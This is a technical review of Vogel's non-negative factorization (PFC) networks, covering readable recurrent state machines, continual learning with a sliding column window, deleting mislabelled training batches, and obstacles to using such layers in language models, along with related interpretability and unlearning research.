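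In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head, a task close to their own work. The clinicians did this first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with prototype explanations as well. The model was a version of ProtoPNet that the researchers had pruned so that four prototypes would cover 80% of its reasoning on average, up from 42%.

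The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations reduced it further to 14.3 days, but this change was not statistically significant. Six clinicians improved with the explanations and four got worse. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit. One clinician complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

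The clinicians' confidence rose slightly when they saw the explanations, but their trust in the model did not change significantly. Some of the rise may have come from practice, because every clinician saw the explanations in the third and last round. The model's estimates were off by only 9.4 days on average, so most of the clinicians would have done better to copy them. The study gives no reason to assume that the explanations helped, though with ten participants it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

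## A recurrent network written as one factorization

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, that carries information from earlier items to later ones. Vogel took the simplest such network and replaced its MLP with a PFC block, so that all the inputs, states, outputs and weights fit into a single matrix factorization. Vogel's clearest example of readable weights is this network trained on a short repeating sequence, because one can copy the rules of the sequence directly from the matrix.

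### From an MLP to a factorization

At step $k$, the ordinary network computes its new state and its output from the previous state $h_{k-1}$ and the current item $x_k$:

$$h_k = \sigma(W_x^T x_k + W_h^T h_{k-1} + b_h), \qquad y_k = W_y h_k + b_y$$

This is an MLP whose input is the previous state stacked on the current item. A PFC block in the same place looks for a non-negative $h_k$ that reconstructs that stacked input, and then predicts the output from the same $h_k$:

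$$W h_k \approx \begin{bmatrix} y_k \\ h_{k-1} \\ x_k \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} W_y \\ W_h \\ W_x \end{bmatrix}$$

In addition to its pieces in $W_x$ and $W_y$, each column of $W$ now has a piece in $W_h$ that accounts for a previous state. The matrix $W_h$ is square because the code of one step is part of the input to the next.

Vogel's $W_h$ points backwards in time, because column $r$ describes the state that came just before entry $r$ became active. Most sequence models instead use a matrix that turns the current state into the next one. For instance, *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy* (2026) describes a dynamic form of NMF in which non-negative matrices predict each code from earlier codes.

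All steps share the same weights, so a sequence of $T$ items becomes one factorization with a column for each step:

$$\begin{bmatrix} y_0 & y_1 & \dots & y_{T-1} \\ h_{-1} & h_0 & \dots & h_{T-2} \\ x_0 & x_1 & \dots & x_{T-1} \end{bmatrix} \approx W \begin{bmatrix} h_0 & h_1 & \dots & h_{T-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

### Inference one step at a time

Almost every state appears twice in this equation, once on each side, and the two copies must be equal. Vogel solves the columns from left to right, repeating the inference update on the first column until $h_0$ stops changing. Vogel then copies $h_0$ into the left-hand matrix as the previous state of the second column, solves for $h_1$, and continues the same way through the remaining columns. This process doesn't use the outputs. One could also update all columns at once and copy the states after each update, but information would then move only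 one step per update, so the first item of a long sequence would take many updates to affect the last state.

As an example, take the pattern 0, 1, 1, repeated forever, with the symbols written as $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A network with three columns can predict it perfectly:

$$W_y = \begin{bmatrix} 0&0&1\\1&1&0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_h = \begin{bmatrix} 0&1&0\\0&0&1\\1&0&0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_x = \begin{bmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&1 \end{bmatrix}$$

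Suppose the last state was $(1,0,0)$ and the new symbol is 1. The stacked input is $(1,0,0,0,1)$, which is the second column of $W_h$ on top of the second column of $W_x$. The new state is $(0,1,0)$, and $W_y$ predicts another 1. When that 1 arrives, the stacked input matches the third column, and the prediction is 0. The same symbol leads to different predictions because the state records which of the two 1s the network has just read.

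A network that starts in the middle of the sequence with an empty state must read a few symbols before its state reflects its position. If the first symbol it reads is a 1, the second and third columns fit equally well, and 0 and 1 both get a score of 0.33 as the next symbol. After a second 1, the scores for 0 and 1 are 0.56 and 0.39, and after the 0 that follows, they are 0.09 and 0.81.

### Memorizing 25 symbols

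Vogel's experiment used a longer pattern made from four symbols:

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1

The training sequence repeated this pattern eight times, for 200 steps in total, and the network had to predict the next symbol at each step. The last symbol alone isn't enough to predict the next one. For example, the network has to keep count to predict when the run of nine 3s will end.

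Vogel trained the network with NMF updates alone, without weight decay or a sparsity penalty. The updates here change all three weight matrices, and no error signal travels back through the sequence. The network can still learn to remember with this local rule because each state has to reconstruct the previous one, which had to reconstruct the one before it.

Vogel tried widths from 25 to 500 columns. Every successful run used exactly 25 columns, and any other columns shrank towards zero. Each of the 25 columns of $W_h$ was nearly one-hot, with a single entry close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The network had become a finite state machine, a list of states with a rule for moving from each to the next.

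In the network with 25 columns, the last column's piece of $W_x$ has a 1 in the row for symbol 1, and its piece of $W_y$ has a 1 in the row for symbol 2, so the column represents a 1 followed by a 2. Its piece of $W_h$ has a 1 in the first row, so the first column was active one step earlier. The last row of $W_h$ has a 1 in the third column, so the third column is active at the next step. A 1 is followed by a 2 in two places in the pattern. If the first column represents a 1, this pair is the one near the start, and if it represents a 3, this pair is the one after the long run.

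As a check, Vogel gave a network with 100 columns the first 15 symbols and let it continue for 50 more steps, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. It reproduced the pattern with a little noise.

Training was reliable only with about 100 columns or more, where the network consistently reached an exact or nearly exact factorization, with a mean squared error below about $10^{-7}$. As the width fell towards 25, Vogel often needed several attempts. One failed run with 50 columns got stuck at an error of 0.112, and its weights did not form a readable machine. Vogel does not report the success rate at each width and did not try to tune the narrow networks.

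Vogel had found much the same in *Positive factor networks*, with a machine of four states and six possible transitions. The states were visible in the data, which made the task easier, but the machine's transitions were random wherever more than one was possible. With six columns, learning sometimes took several attempts, and with eight it always succeeded. It succeeded even when the training data were the sum of three runs of the machine at different strengths, so that no run appeared by itself.

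### Why the weights come out sparse

Vogel found the sparse weights surprising and offers an informal explanation. If a column of $W_h$ has two positive entries, two columns must have been active at the previous step, and both need explaining in turn. Learning should therefore tend towards the sparsest solution.

For a network with exactly 25 columns, one can prove that non-negativity allows no other exact solution. Multiplying a state by $W_h$ repeatedly gives the earlier states one step at a time, and multiplying any of these by $W_x$ gives the symbol read at that step. The current state therefore determines all recent symbols through linear maps. The symbol 0 occurs once in the pattern, so it lies a different number of steps back at each of the 25 positions. This makes the 25 states linearly independent, so each state needs at least 25 entries.

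With exactly 25 entries, the states must repeat along with the pattern, and 25 multiplications by $W_h$ bring every state back to itself:

$$W_h^{25} = I \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad W_h^{-1} = W_h^{24}$$

So $W_h$ and its inverse are both non-negative. Undoing a mixture takes subtraction, so this is possible only if $W_h$ mixes nothing, with one non-zero entry in each row and column. The states are also one-hot, up to scale, because $W_h$ passes activity around a single loop, which makes every column active equally often, and a column that supplies the symbol 0 can be active only once per pattern. The argument fails if the weights can be negative, and many non-sparse solutions then become possible.

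*Learning Hidden Markov Models using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2008) factorizes a table of probabilities linking past symbols to future ones. It relies on the fact that, under ideal conditions, the smallest number of parts that reproduces the table exactly is the number of states in the process that generated it.

The proof does not cover wider networks, which have other exact solutions. In the three-column example, one could replace the second column with two copies, each active at half strength, and set both matching entries in the next column of $W_h$ to one half, and the prediction would still be perfect. Vogel's informal argument doesn't rule this out either, so something in the training must favour the version without copies.

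Rescaling is a likely reason that unused columns of $W$ shrink to zero. After an update, Vogel takes the largest entry in each column of $W$ and the largest entry in the matching row of $H$, and rescales both so that each has the average of the two as its maximum. If no step uses a column, its row in $H$ is zero, so every rescaling halves the column. The older experiments also suggest that scaling matters. When Vogel forced every column to sum to 1, the two surplus columns became duplicates of useful ones. They shrank to zero after Vogel dropped that rule and switched to a sparse version of NMF.

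Researchers have also obtained readable state machines without factorization. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) describes networks that move among a limited set of learned states with explicit probabilities, so one can read the states off the trained model. In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) instead extract machines from ordinary networks after training. They recovered faithful machines for every language in the Tomita benchmark, a set of simple artificial languages.

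Vogel did not try such a method on an ordinary network trained on the 25 symbols. It would not be hard for a fixed loop, since one could run the network through the pattern once and record its states in order. The advantage of the factorized network is that one can read the rules from its weights without running it.

### Copying a random sequence

The copy task needs a different kind of memory. The network reads ten random symbols, then padding symbols, and then a signal to repeat the ten symbols in order. There are far too many possible sequences to give each its own state. Vogel compared a factorized network, again trained with NMF updates alone, with an ordinary recurrent network, both with 1,024 hidden units. Vogel trained the ordinary one with and without backpropagation through time, which sends gradients back through all earlier steps.

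| Padding | Factorized, NMF updates only | Ordinary, gradients through time | Ordinary, no gradients through time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Perfect in most runs | Perfect | Never perfect |
| 10 | Perfect after several attempts | Perfect runs possible | Never perfect |
| 15 | No better than chance | Perfect runs possible | Never perfect |

Only the factorized network solved the copy task without gradients through time, but the ordinary network retained information for longer when trained with those gradients. Vogel reports no copy-task result for a factorized network trained with gradients. The factorized network's performance fell to chance when negative weights were allowed.

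At a padding of 15, the network had enough columns to solve the task, but the NMF updates did not find a solution. A non-negative network can solve the task with a state divided into slots, where the first slot holds the current symbol, the second holds the previous one, and so on. Each column moves one possible symbol from one slot to the next. With 15 padding symbols, the network has to look back 25 steps, which takes 26 slots. With ten possible symbols per slot, this solution uses 260 columns, about a quarter of those available.

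These delays are also short for this task. Vogel took the setup from *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks* (Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio, 2015), which describes a network whose state-to-state matrix preserves the length of the state vector. That network solved the task with delays of 100 to 500 steps. *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) extended the delays to 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

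### Reading digits column by column

In Sequential MNIST, the network receives a handwritten digit as a series of 28 pixel columns, from one side to the other, and classifies the digit at the end. Vogel used backpropagation with ten inference updates per column, so gradients that run through the whole sequence pass through 280 consecutive updates. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with and without gradients through time.

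| Network | Hidden units | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized, NMF | 512 | 98.56 | 77.43 |
| Factorized, semi-NMF | 512 | 98.16 | 96.23 |
| Ordinary | 512 | 97.94 | 83.33 |
| Factorized, NMF | 2,048 | 98.66 | 75.81 |
| Factorized, semi-NMF | 2,048 | 99.00 | 97.16 |
| Ordinary | 2,048 | 98.66 | 94.06 |

When trained with backpropagation through time, the non-negative network correctly classified 62 more of the 10,000 test images than the ordinary network at the smaller size, and tied with it at the larger. The factorized results come from single runs, so small differences may be chance. Still, non-negative weights evidently reduced accuracy little, if at all.

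Without gradients through time, the non-negative network did worst at both sizes, and making it wider did not help. Semi-NMF did best. On the copy task, by contrast, only non-negative weights worked, although Vogel trained those networks by a different method. Vogel does not explain the drop. The non-negative network should be the easiest to read, but it needed gradients through time for this task, whereas it had learned the 25 symbols without them.

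### Separating vocals from music

The last task was to recover the vocals from a mixed song. MUSDB18 contains 150 songs, about ten hours of music, with separate recordings of the vocals, drums, bass and other instruments. Vogel trained on 100 songs and tested on 50, using 1,024 hidden units and propagating gradients through time. Averaged over three runs, the factorized network's test loss was 0.002497, about a third lower than the ordinary network's 0.003657.

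The losses give no evidence that the superposition property helped the factorized network generalize from limited data, as Vogel had hoped it would. In both networks, the training loss was about as high as the validation loss, so neither was overfitting, and the factorized network did better because it fit the data better. Its extra computation at every step or its higher learning rate could explain the better fit. Vogel acknowledges that both networks fall well short of the best systems for this task.

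The result provides even less evidence about whether the parts are readable, because this network had negative weights and no reconstruction loss. Inference still optimized the reconstruction, but the training loss measured only how well the network predicted the vocals, so nothing pushed the columns to resemble the sounds of voices or instruments.

Vogel knew of no earlier unrolled recurrent network based on factorization, but Wisdom, Powers and colleagues had trained one with non-negative weights to remove background noise from speech, in *Deep Recurrent NMF for Speech Separation by Unfolding Iterative Thresholding* (2017). Some of the network's parts are spectra of speech and the rest are spectra of noise, and it keeps the share of the sound that the speech parts account for.

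Its memory is simpler than that of Vogel's network. The previous code is only the starting point for the next search, and the new code does not have to reconstruct it. The starting point affects the new code because the network stops after two or five updates. It would make no difference if the search ran until it reached a unique best code.

Wisdom and colleagues compared it with LSTMs, recurrent networks that use learned gates to control what they remember. The table gives each method's best test result in decibels, where higher values mean cleaner speech.

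| Method | All training data | One tenth of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse NMF | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| Recurrent NMF | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| LSTM | 13.3 | 11.6 |

Recurrent NMF performed only a little worse with less data, and with one tenth of the data it slightly outperformed the LSTM. This supports the idea that a non-negative factorization can help when data are scarce more strongly than the MUSDB18 result does. Wisdom and colleagues started the network from spectra learned by ordinary NMF and describe it as interpretable even after training. But they don't show what the parts look like after training, which gives every update its own copy of them.

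### A known machine and unknown ones

Vogel picked the 25-symbol sequence because its state machine was known in advance. The sequence is therefore a good test of whether the weights can take a readable form, but Vogel already knew what to look for in them. Vogel gives no comparable interpretation of the networks trained on the harder tasks.

The copy task would have been a natural next step, because the slots described above are a known solution and one could check whether the columns of a successful network chain together in the same way. There is no known solution of this kind for digits and songs. In a network trained on them, many entries of the state may be active at once, and each column of $W_h$ may then point back to a mixture of earlier entries. Following one chain from column to column would then not be enough to explain a prediction.

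## Confining what is learned to known columns

Networks that learn new material often lose what they learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In a PFC block the loss is visible because each column of $W_x$ is a picture. Vogel trained a block on two digits at a time, starting with 0 and 1, and displayed 100 of its parts after each pair. After the first pair, the parts looked like zeros, ones or noise. After the second, twos and threes had appeared, and some of the zeros and ones had begun to fade. By the time the block had learned 8 and 9, many of the zeros and ones were badly degraded.

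Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. An arc learned from zeros also fits pieces of a 3, so inference uses it for images of 3s, and every update then pulls it towards the new digit. Weight decay may add to the fading by shrinking parts that the new digits don't use.

A nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this problem because storing a new example leaves the old ones unchanged, and deleting an example removes its effect completely. Vogel tried to give the PFC block both advantages by limiting which columns each training batch may change.

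### The sliding window

Vogel modified RMSprop, a standard training algorithm, so that each update changes only $L$ neighbouring columns of $W_x$ and the same columns of $W_y$. This window starts at the left edge and moves right by $s$ columns after every update, where $s$ is the sweep speed and can be a fraction. Counting from zero, update $t$ can change column $j$ only if

$$s\,t \;\le\; j \;<\; s\,t + L$$

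so each column stays open for about $L/s$ updates. For the pairs of digits, Vogel used a window of 15 columns and a speed of 0.25. The window therefore moved one column every four updates, and each column had about 60 updates in which to learn.

Columns to the left of the window keep their values for the rest of the run, while those to the right still hold the small random values they started with. A window that is too narrow or moves too fast passes columns before they have learned anything useful. If it is too wide, the digits may change while a column is still inside it. A slow sweep leaves many columns unused, and a fast one runs out of columns before training ends unless the designer adds more.

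When training repeats the same batches in the same order, Vogel returns the window to the left edge at the start of every epoch (full pass through the data). Batch $i$ then always updates the same columns, and a record of the window's positions shows which ones.

The amount of a frozen part can still change when the block learns new parts, because inference uses all the columns. Suppose the part $a = (1,1,0)$ is frozen and the block later learns $b = (0,1,1)$. For the image $(0,1,0)$, the amount of $a$ falls from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac13$, and $b$ also gets $\tfrac13$. The score that $a$ contributes to its label therefore falls by a third, although none of $a$'s weights has changed.

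### Learning digits in pairs

The pairs of digits form a standard test, Split MNIST. Vogel used its hardest version, in which the network must choose among all ten digits without being told which pair an image comes from. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) compared many methods on this version. Regularization methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier digits, failed completely. Only replay methods worked well. These mix the new training data with stored old images or imitations of them generated by a second network.

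In the table, the tuned MLP and the two PFC blocks are Vogel's, and the other results come from van de Ven and Tolias.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| MLP, standard training | 19.90% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 20.01% |
| MLP, tuned learning rate | 40.11% |
| PFC block | 67.07% |
| Replay of generated images | 90.79% |
| Replay of generated images with soft labels | 91.79% |
| PFC block with sliding window | 93.73% |
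| Replay of 2,000 stored images, also used to classify | 94.57% |
| MLP trained on all digits together | 97.94% |

The MLP at the top scores about what a network would get by recognizing only the last pair. Vogel doubled that score only by lowering the learning rate, from $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. The unmodified PFC block forgot much less than the tuned MLP, with about as many weights. Adding the window raised the block's accuracy by another 27 points. At the end, the frozen parts from each pair still looked like that pair's two digits.

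Vogel calls the result "somewhat competitive" with replay, which is a fair description of the numbers. But each PFC figure comes from a single run, while van de Ven and Tolias averaged 20 runs per method. The larger problem is that Vogel's training also used old data. After each epoch, Vogel measured the loss on held-out validation images from all the pairs so far, and moved to the next pair once that loss stopped falling. In the run without the window, this rule ended training on 8 and 9 after one epoch, because learning them better would have further reduced accuracy on the earlier digits.

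Vogel set aside about 9,000 training images (15%) for validation. By the last pair of digits, about 7,200 of these showed earlier digits, several times the 2,000 images that the best replay method stores. They did not change the weights directly, but they determined when training stopped. *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (2024) describes the usual rule, under which a learner cannot access any data from earlier or later tasks.

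Vogel also adjusted the sweep speed until training finished, at column 1,357, without using up all 2,000 available columns. Someone who doesn't know how much data is coming cannot choose a speed this way. According to *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024), most studies similarly tune their settings on the same sequence of tasks they report results for, which is impossible in real use. The 93.73% result therefore shows that protecting columns can work well under favourable settings, but a user would probably get a lower figure.

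Adding capacity for new data had also been tried before. *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning* (2020) describes a model that adds expert networks as data arrive, and reports significantly better accuracy on Split MNIST than replay methods. Replay remains common, however. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) uses a buffer of up to 200 old images on Split MNIST to keep the network from collapsing.

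### Sorted training data

Vogel's next experiment used all ten digits in every epoch but sorted the images by label, so the network trained on all the zeros, then all the ones, and so on. This is easier than Split MNIST because every digit appears again in the next epoch. All the networks had the same number of weights, with 2,600 hidden units or parts in use.

| Network | Shuffled | Sorted by label |
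|---|---|---|
| MLP | 97.91% | 84.92% |
| PFC block | 97.88% | 88.19% |
| PFC block with sliding window | 96.02% | 96.06% |

The window lowers performance by nearly two points on shuffled data, presumably because each column learns from only a small share of the images. But it also makes the order of the data irrelevant, because zeros and nines update different columns and so can't overwrite each other. Some of the eight-point gain on sorted data may come from a difference in weight decay, which Vogel used for the PFC block without the window but not for the block with it.

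Vogel did not try the window on an MLP, writing that the modelling assumptions appear incompatible. One reason it might work poorly there is that a frozen hidden unit in an MLP responds to a new digit as strongly as before, whatever the newer units do, whereas in a PFC block some of the old part's amount shifts to a new part that fits the image better. An MLP with most of its hidden units frozen at each step would still have been a useful control. Without it, we can't tell how much of the benefit depends on factorization.

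### Deleting mislabelled images

If the window's record shows which columns each batch changed, it should be possible to remove a bad batch's effects after training. Vogel tested this by mislabeling every image in batches 500 to 800 of the 1,020 in each epoch, about 30% of the training images. Each label was raised by one, so a 3 was labeled "4" and a 9 was labeled "0". The images were shuffled but kept in a fixed order, and the window returned to the left edge every epoch.

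While it processed those batches, the window covered columns 1,250 to 2,050. Vogel set all of them to zero in both matrices.

| Block | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained with the bad labels | 83.81% |
| After zeroing the columns | 92.77% |
| Trained from scratch without the bad batches | 95.35% |

Zeroing took no further training and recovered about 78% of the lost accuracy. The remaining gap is 2.6 points, or 258 test images.

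Some of that gap may come from useful knowledge that the deletion removed. The column numbers fit a window of 50 columns that moves 2.5 columns per batch. If so, the 19 good batches just before the bad ones and the 19 just after them also trained some of the deleted columns. The bad batches themselves paired good pictures of digits with wrong labels, so their columns of $W_x$ probably held useful strokes. Someone who knew the correct labels could have kept those strokes and retrained only $W_y$, which Vogel did not try.

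Scattered errors would be much worse. A window of this size and speed moves to entirely new columns every 20 batches, so one bad batch in every 20 would implicate nearly the whole block. This could happen with only 51 mislabeled images out of 51,000, one in each bad batch. Vogel acknowledges that the method works best when the bad batches are contiguous, since removing one bad image means discarding everything that may have been learned from its batch.

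Deletion also leaves some of the bad batches' influence in place. Vogel writes that any knowledge from those batches must lie in the columns that the window covered. This is true of the updates the batches made, but they can also affect the weights learned for other columns. In a simple example, an image has one pixel with brightness 1 and the label A. A block with the single part $w_x = 1$ needs a weight of 1 to give A a score of 1. If mislabelled data have already produced an identical part whose only weight is for label B, inference from zero splits the pixel evenly between the two parts. The good part then has an amount of $\tfrac12$ and needs a weight of 2 for A. No bad batch updated the good part, but its weight is still 2 after the bad part is deleted, so the score for A is twice what it should be.

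### What counts as having unlearned

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a model, and privacy law is a large part of its motivation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines exact unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning only requires the model to be close to that retrained model in its weights or behaviour. Vogel's method is approximate because it leaves traces in the surviving columns.

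SISA, an older exact unlearning method, confines what is learned more strictly. It divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions. Deleting an image requires retraining only the model whose shard contained it, because the other models never interacted with that model during training. The columns of a PFC block are less separate, since they compete for every image.

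Vogel's only evidence of unlearning is accuracy on the test set. That is a sensible measure for repairing a classifier, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted their data removed. The usual test is membership inference, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether a given example was in its training data. An attack should do no better on the unlearned model than on one retrained without the data. *Unlearning Comparator* (2025) points out that a developer can defeat simple attacks by making the outputs less confident, so it compares the full distribution of outputs with the retrained model's. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) found that the choice of attack can change which unlearning method looks better. Vogel had already trained the block needed for such comparisons, the one that scored 95.35%, but reports only its accuracy.

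Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, argue that a model's outputs are not enough to verify unlearning, however one analyses them. They look for changes inside an image classifier and require these changes to be larger for the forgotten images than for similar images the model was supposed to keep. A PFC block could easily be tested this way by comparing its codes before and after deletion, but it might well fail. Vogel had shuffled the data, so the deleted columns held strokes from all ten digits, and removing them probably changed the codes of correctly labelled images about as much as those of mislabelled ones.

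Another standard for unlearning is how easily the forgotten knowledge returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) notes that a model retrained without the forgotten content should not regain it from further training on harmless data, but an unlearned model often does. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) measures how quickly a model relearns the forgotten data itself. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) calls for forgetting in the worst case rather than on average, preserved usefulness, and resistance to recovery attempts. Vogel's experiment covers preserved usefulness.

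Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran a relearning test on a design that resembles Vogel's. They trained a language model on Wikipedia, confined its knowledge of biology to a small set of weights, and then set those weights to zero. Undoing the removal took 350 steps of retraining on biology. A model that had never seen articles labelled as biology took 325 steps, and one that had unlearned biology after ordinary training took only 50. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by suppressing medical knowledge during training, and their largest model needed over 20 times as much medical text to relearn it as a model trained on filtered data. Slow relearning is useful against misuse, but it is a different goal from exact unlearning, since a model that relearns unusually slowly also differs from one that never saw the data.

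Results from two papers favour confining knowledge from the start over searching for it later. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted personal data about invented people in known weights of language models, then checked whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than other weights. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the best existing method scored 0.515 for email addresses. A simple method given the location scored 0.915, and fewer of the addresses resurfaced after further training. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) tested four ways of locating knowledge after training, and none beat edits that ignored location. Vogel's record of window positions supplies the location without a search.

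Vogel's design is limited because it sorts knowledge by when it arrived rather than by subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which Shilov and colleagues build on, assigns data to weights by subject, so the examples to remove can be anywhere in the training data. Shilov and colleagues also switch off the removable weights while the model trains on data that is certain to be kept. The other weights then learn to work without them, which should reduce the kind of trace left in the one-pixel example. A PFC block could do the same by leaving chosen columns out of inference for some batches.

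Sorting by subject helps most when nobody has found all the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that even retraining on the remaining data fails to repair a model unless developers have identified nearly all the manipulated examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore does not treat a retrained model as the gold standard in such cases. Vogel knew every bad batch, but the columns for any unnoticed batch would have stayed in the model. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens (words or pieces of words). After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of it, because most of what it learned from the unlabelled text had also gone into the reserved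 weights.

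## Use at the scale of language models

As of 5 December 2026, no published work appears to have trained PFC blocks, or similar layers that solve for a code against stored parts, on a large image collection such as ImageNet or on the text that language models learn from. Vogel's largest image classifier has about 15 million weights, and the Bremen group's convolutional stacks have fewer than 170,000. Geng and colleagues ran their NMF module inside larger image networks, but it stores no parts. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* has no heading for factorized layers in its chapter on networks that are interpretable by design, though it has headings for sparse features, sparse weights and sparse attention.

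Researchers working with large models use NMF mainly to analyse trained networks. Those who want language-model layers to be interpretable from the start have chosen designs without NMF.

### What stands in the way

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

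$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. A PFC block in place of the MLP would have to reconstruct $x'$, whose entries can be positive or negative, so it would need semi-NMF. In many transformers the hidden activations inside the MLP are signed as well. Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, could not use plain NMF for this reason: their models used GELU, a smooth relative of relu that dips slightly below zero. They switched to convex NMF, which requires every part to be a weighted average of actual activations:

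$$V \approx WH, \qquad W = VG$$

where $G$ and $H$ have no negative entries and the weights in each average add up to 1. Such a part can still have negative entries, but it can't drift far from anything the network produced.

One could avoid negative inputs by splitting each entry into a positive and a negative channel, much as Hoyer did with bright and dark spots in natural scenes. But the entries of the residual stream, unlike pixels, are not natural units. Apart from details of how the layers normalize their input, the model's predictions stay the same if one rotates every vector in the stream and adjusts the matrices that read from it and write to it. The rotation changes which entries are negative, so non-negative parts fitted to an existing model would depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Training a model from scratch with NMF blocks might produce axes that suit them.

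Iterative inference is the next obstacle. With ten inference steps, a PFC block takes 21 matrix products, compared with two for an MLP. Each layer needs the output of the one below, so a model with 32 layers would run 320 inference steps in sequence for every token it generates.

The parts would also be harder to inspect. In a block trained on digits, a column of $W_x$ is a picture, but deep in a language model it is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. To find out what it stands for, researchers have to collect passages in which the part is strongly active, or the words that it makes more likely, and they usually have another language model guess what these have in common.

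A layer at the scale of a language model would have many parts to label. In *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025) trained replacement layers for language models with up to 86,015 units each. Looking through the largest at five seconds per unit would take about 119 hours.

Vogel also suggested a factorized attention block but did not test it. Ordinary attention partly resembles a factorization, because its output for each token is a non-negatively weighted sum of vectors from other tokens. However, attention sets those weights by comparing tokens in pairs, without accounting for whether two of them supply the same information. The vectors are also computed from the input text, so there is no fixed set of parts to inspect.

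### Semi-NMF on a trained model

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* describes the most direct use of the method on language models. The researchers recorded the hidden activations of one MLP while the model processed text, with one column of $V$ per token, and factorized $V$ by minimizing the squared error. Each column of $W$ is a pattern over the MLP's hidden neurons, and multiplying it by the MLP's output matrix gives the direction in which that pattern changes the residual stream.

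With $H$ fixed, the best $W$ has a closed formula, since its entries may take either sign. For $H$, the researchers used the multiplicative rule of Ding, Li and Jordan:

$$H \leftarrow H \odot \sqrt{\frac{[W^TV]_+ + [W^TW]_-\,H}{[W^TV]_- + [W^TW]_+\,H}}$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and $[\cdot]_-$ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones. For signed data, the rule moves each negative term across the fraction bar, so the numerator and denominator both stay non-negative.

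At each training step, the method keeps only the 1% of entries in each column of $W$ that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, this leaves about 143 of a layer's 14,336 neurons in each column. For the much smaller GPT-2 Small, the researchers kept 5%. This step limits how many neurons belong to a part, but not how many parts a token uses.

The text consisted of only 200 sentences, which a language model wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. The researchers factorized the activations into 100, 200, 300 or 400 parts, so the largest factorization had two parts for every sentence. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled the parts. In early layers, it based each label on the passages where that part had its largest values in $H$. One part in Llama responded to forms of the word "resonate", and another to passages about historical records.

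To test the labels, the researchers had five new sentences written that expressed the concept and five that did not. For each sentence they took the highest cosine similarity between the part and the activations of any token. The score of a part is

$$S = \log \frac{\text{average similarity on concept sentences}}{\text{average similarity on neutral sentences}}$$

More than three quarters of the parts scored above zero. In Llama with 100 parts, the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last layer. With natural logarithms, these are ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6, so a typical part in the last layer barely distinguishes its concept from neutral text.

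The scores were about as good as those of published sparse autoencoders, and better than those of small ones that the researchers trained on the same 200 sentences. The small autoencoders were a weak baseline because training on so little data was unstable. The test also compares each part with the activations separately, as a dense layer would, rather than using inferred codes, so one part cannot explain away another.

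The researchers also tested whether a part can change what the model writes. They amplified each part while the model continued the phrase "I think that", trying seven strengths in both directions with eight continuations each. GPT-4o-mini rated the results from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting. Semi-NMF beat the sparse autoencoders in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, which needs labelled examples and subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on concept sentences.

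The steering was weak in absolute terms. Llama's average scores, out of a possible 2, ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, even though each part was judged at its best setting.

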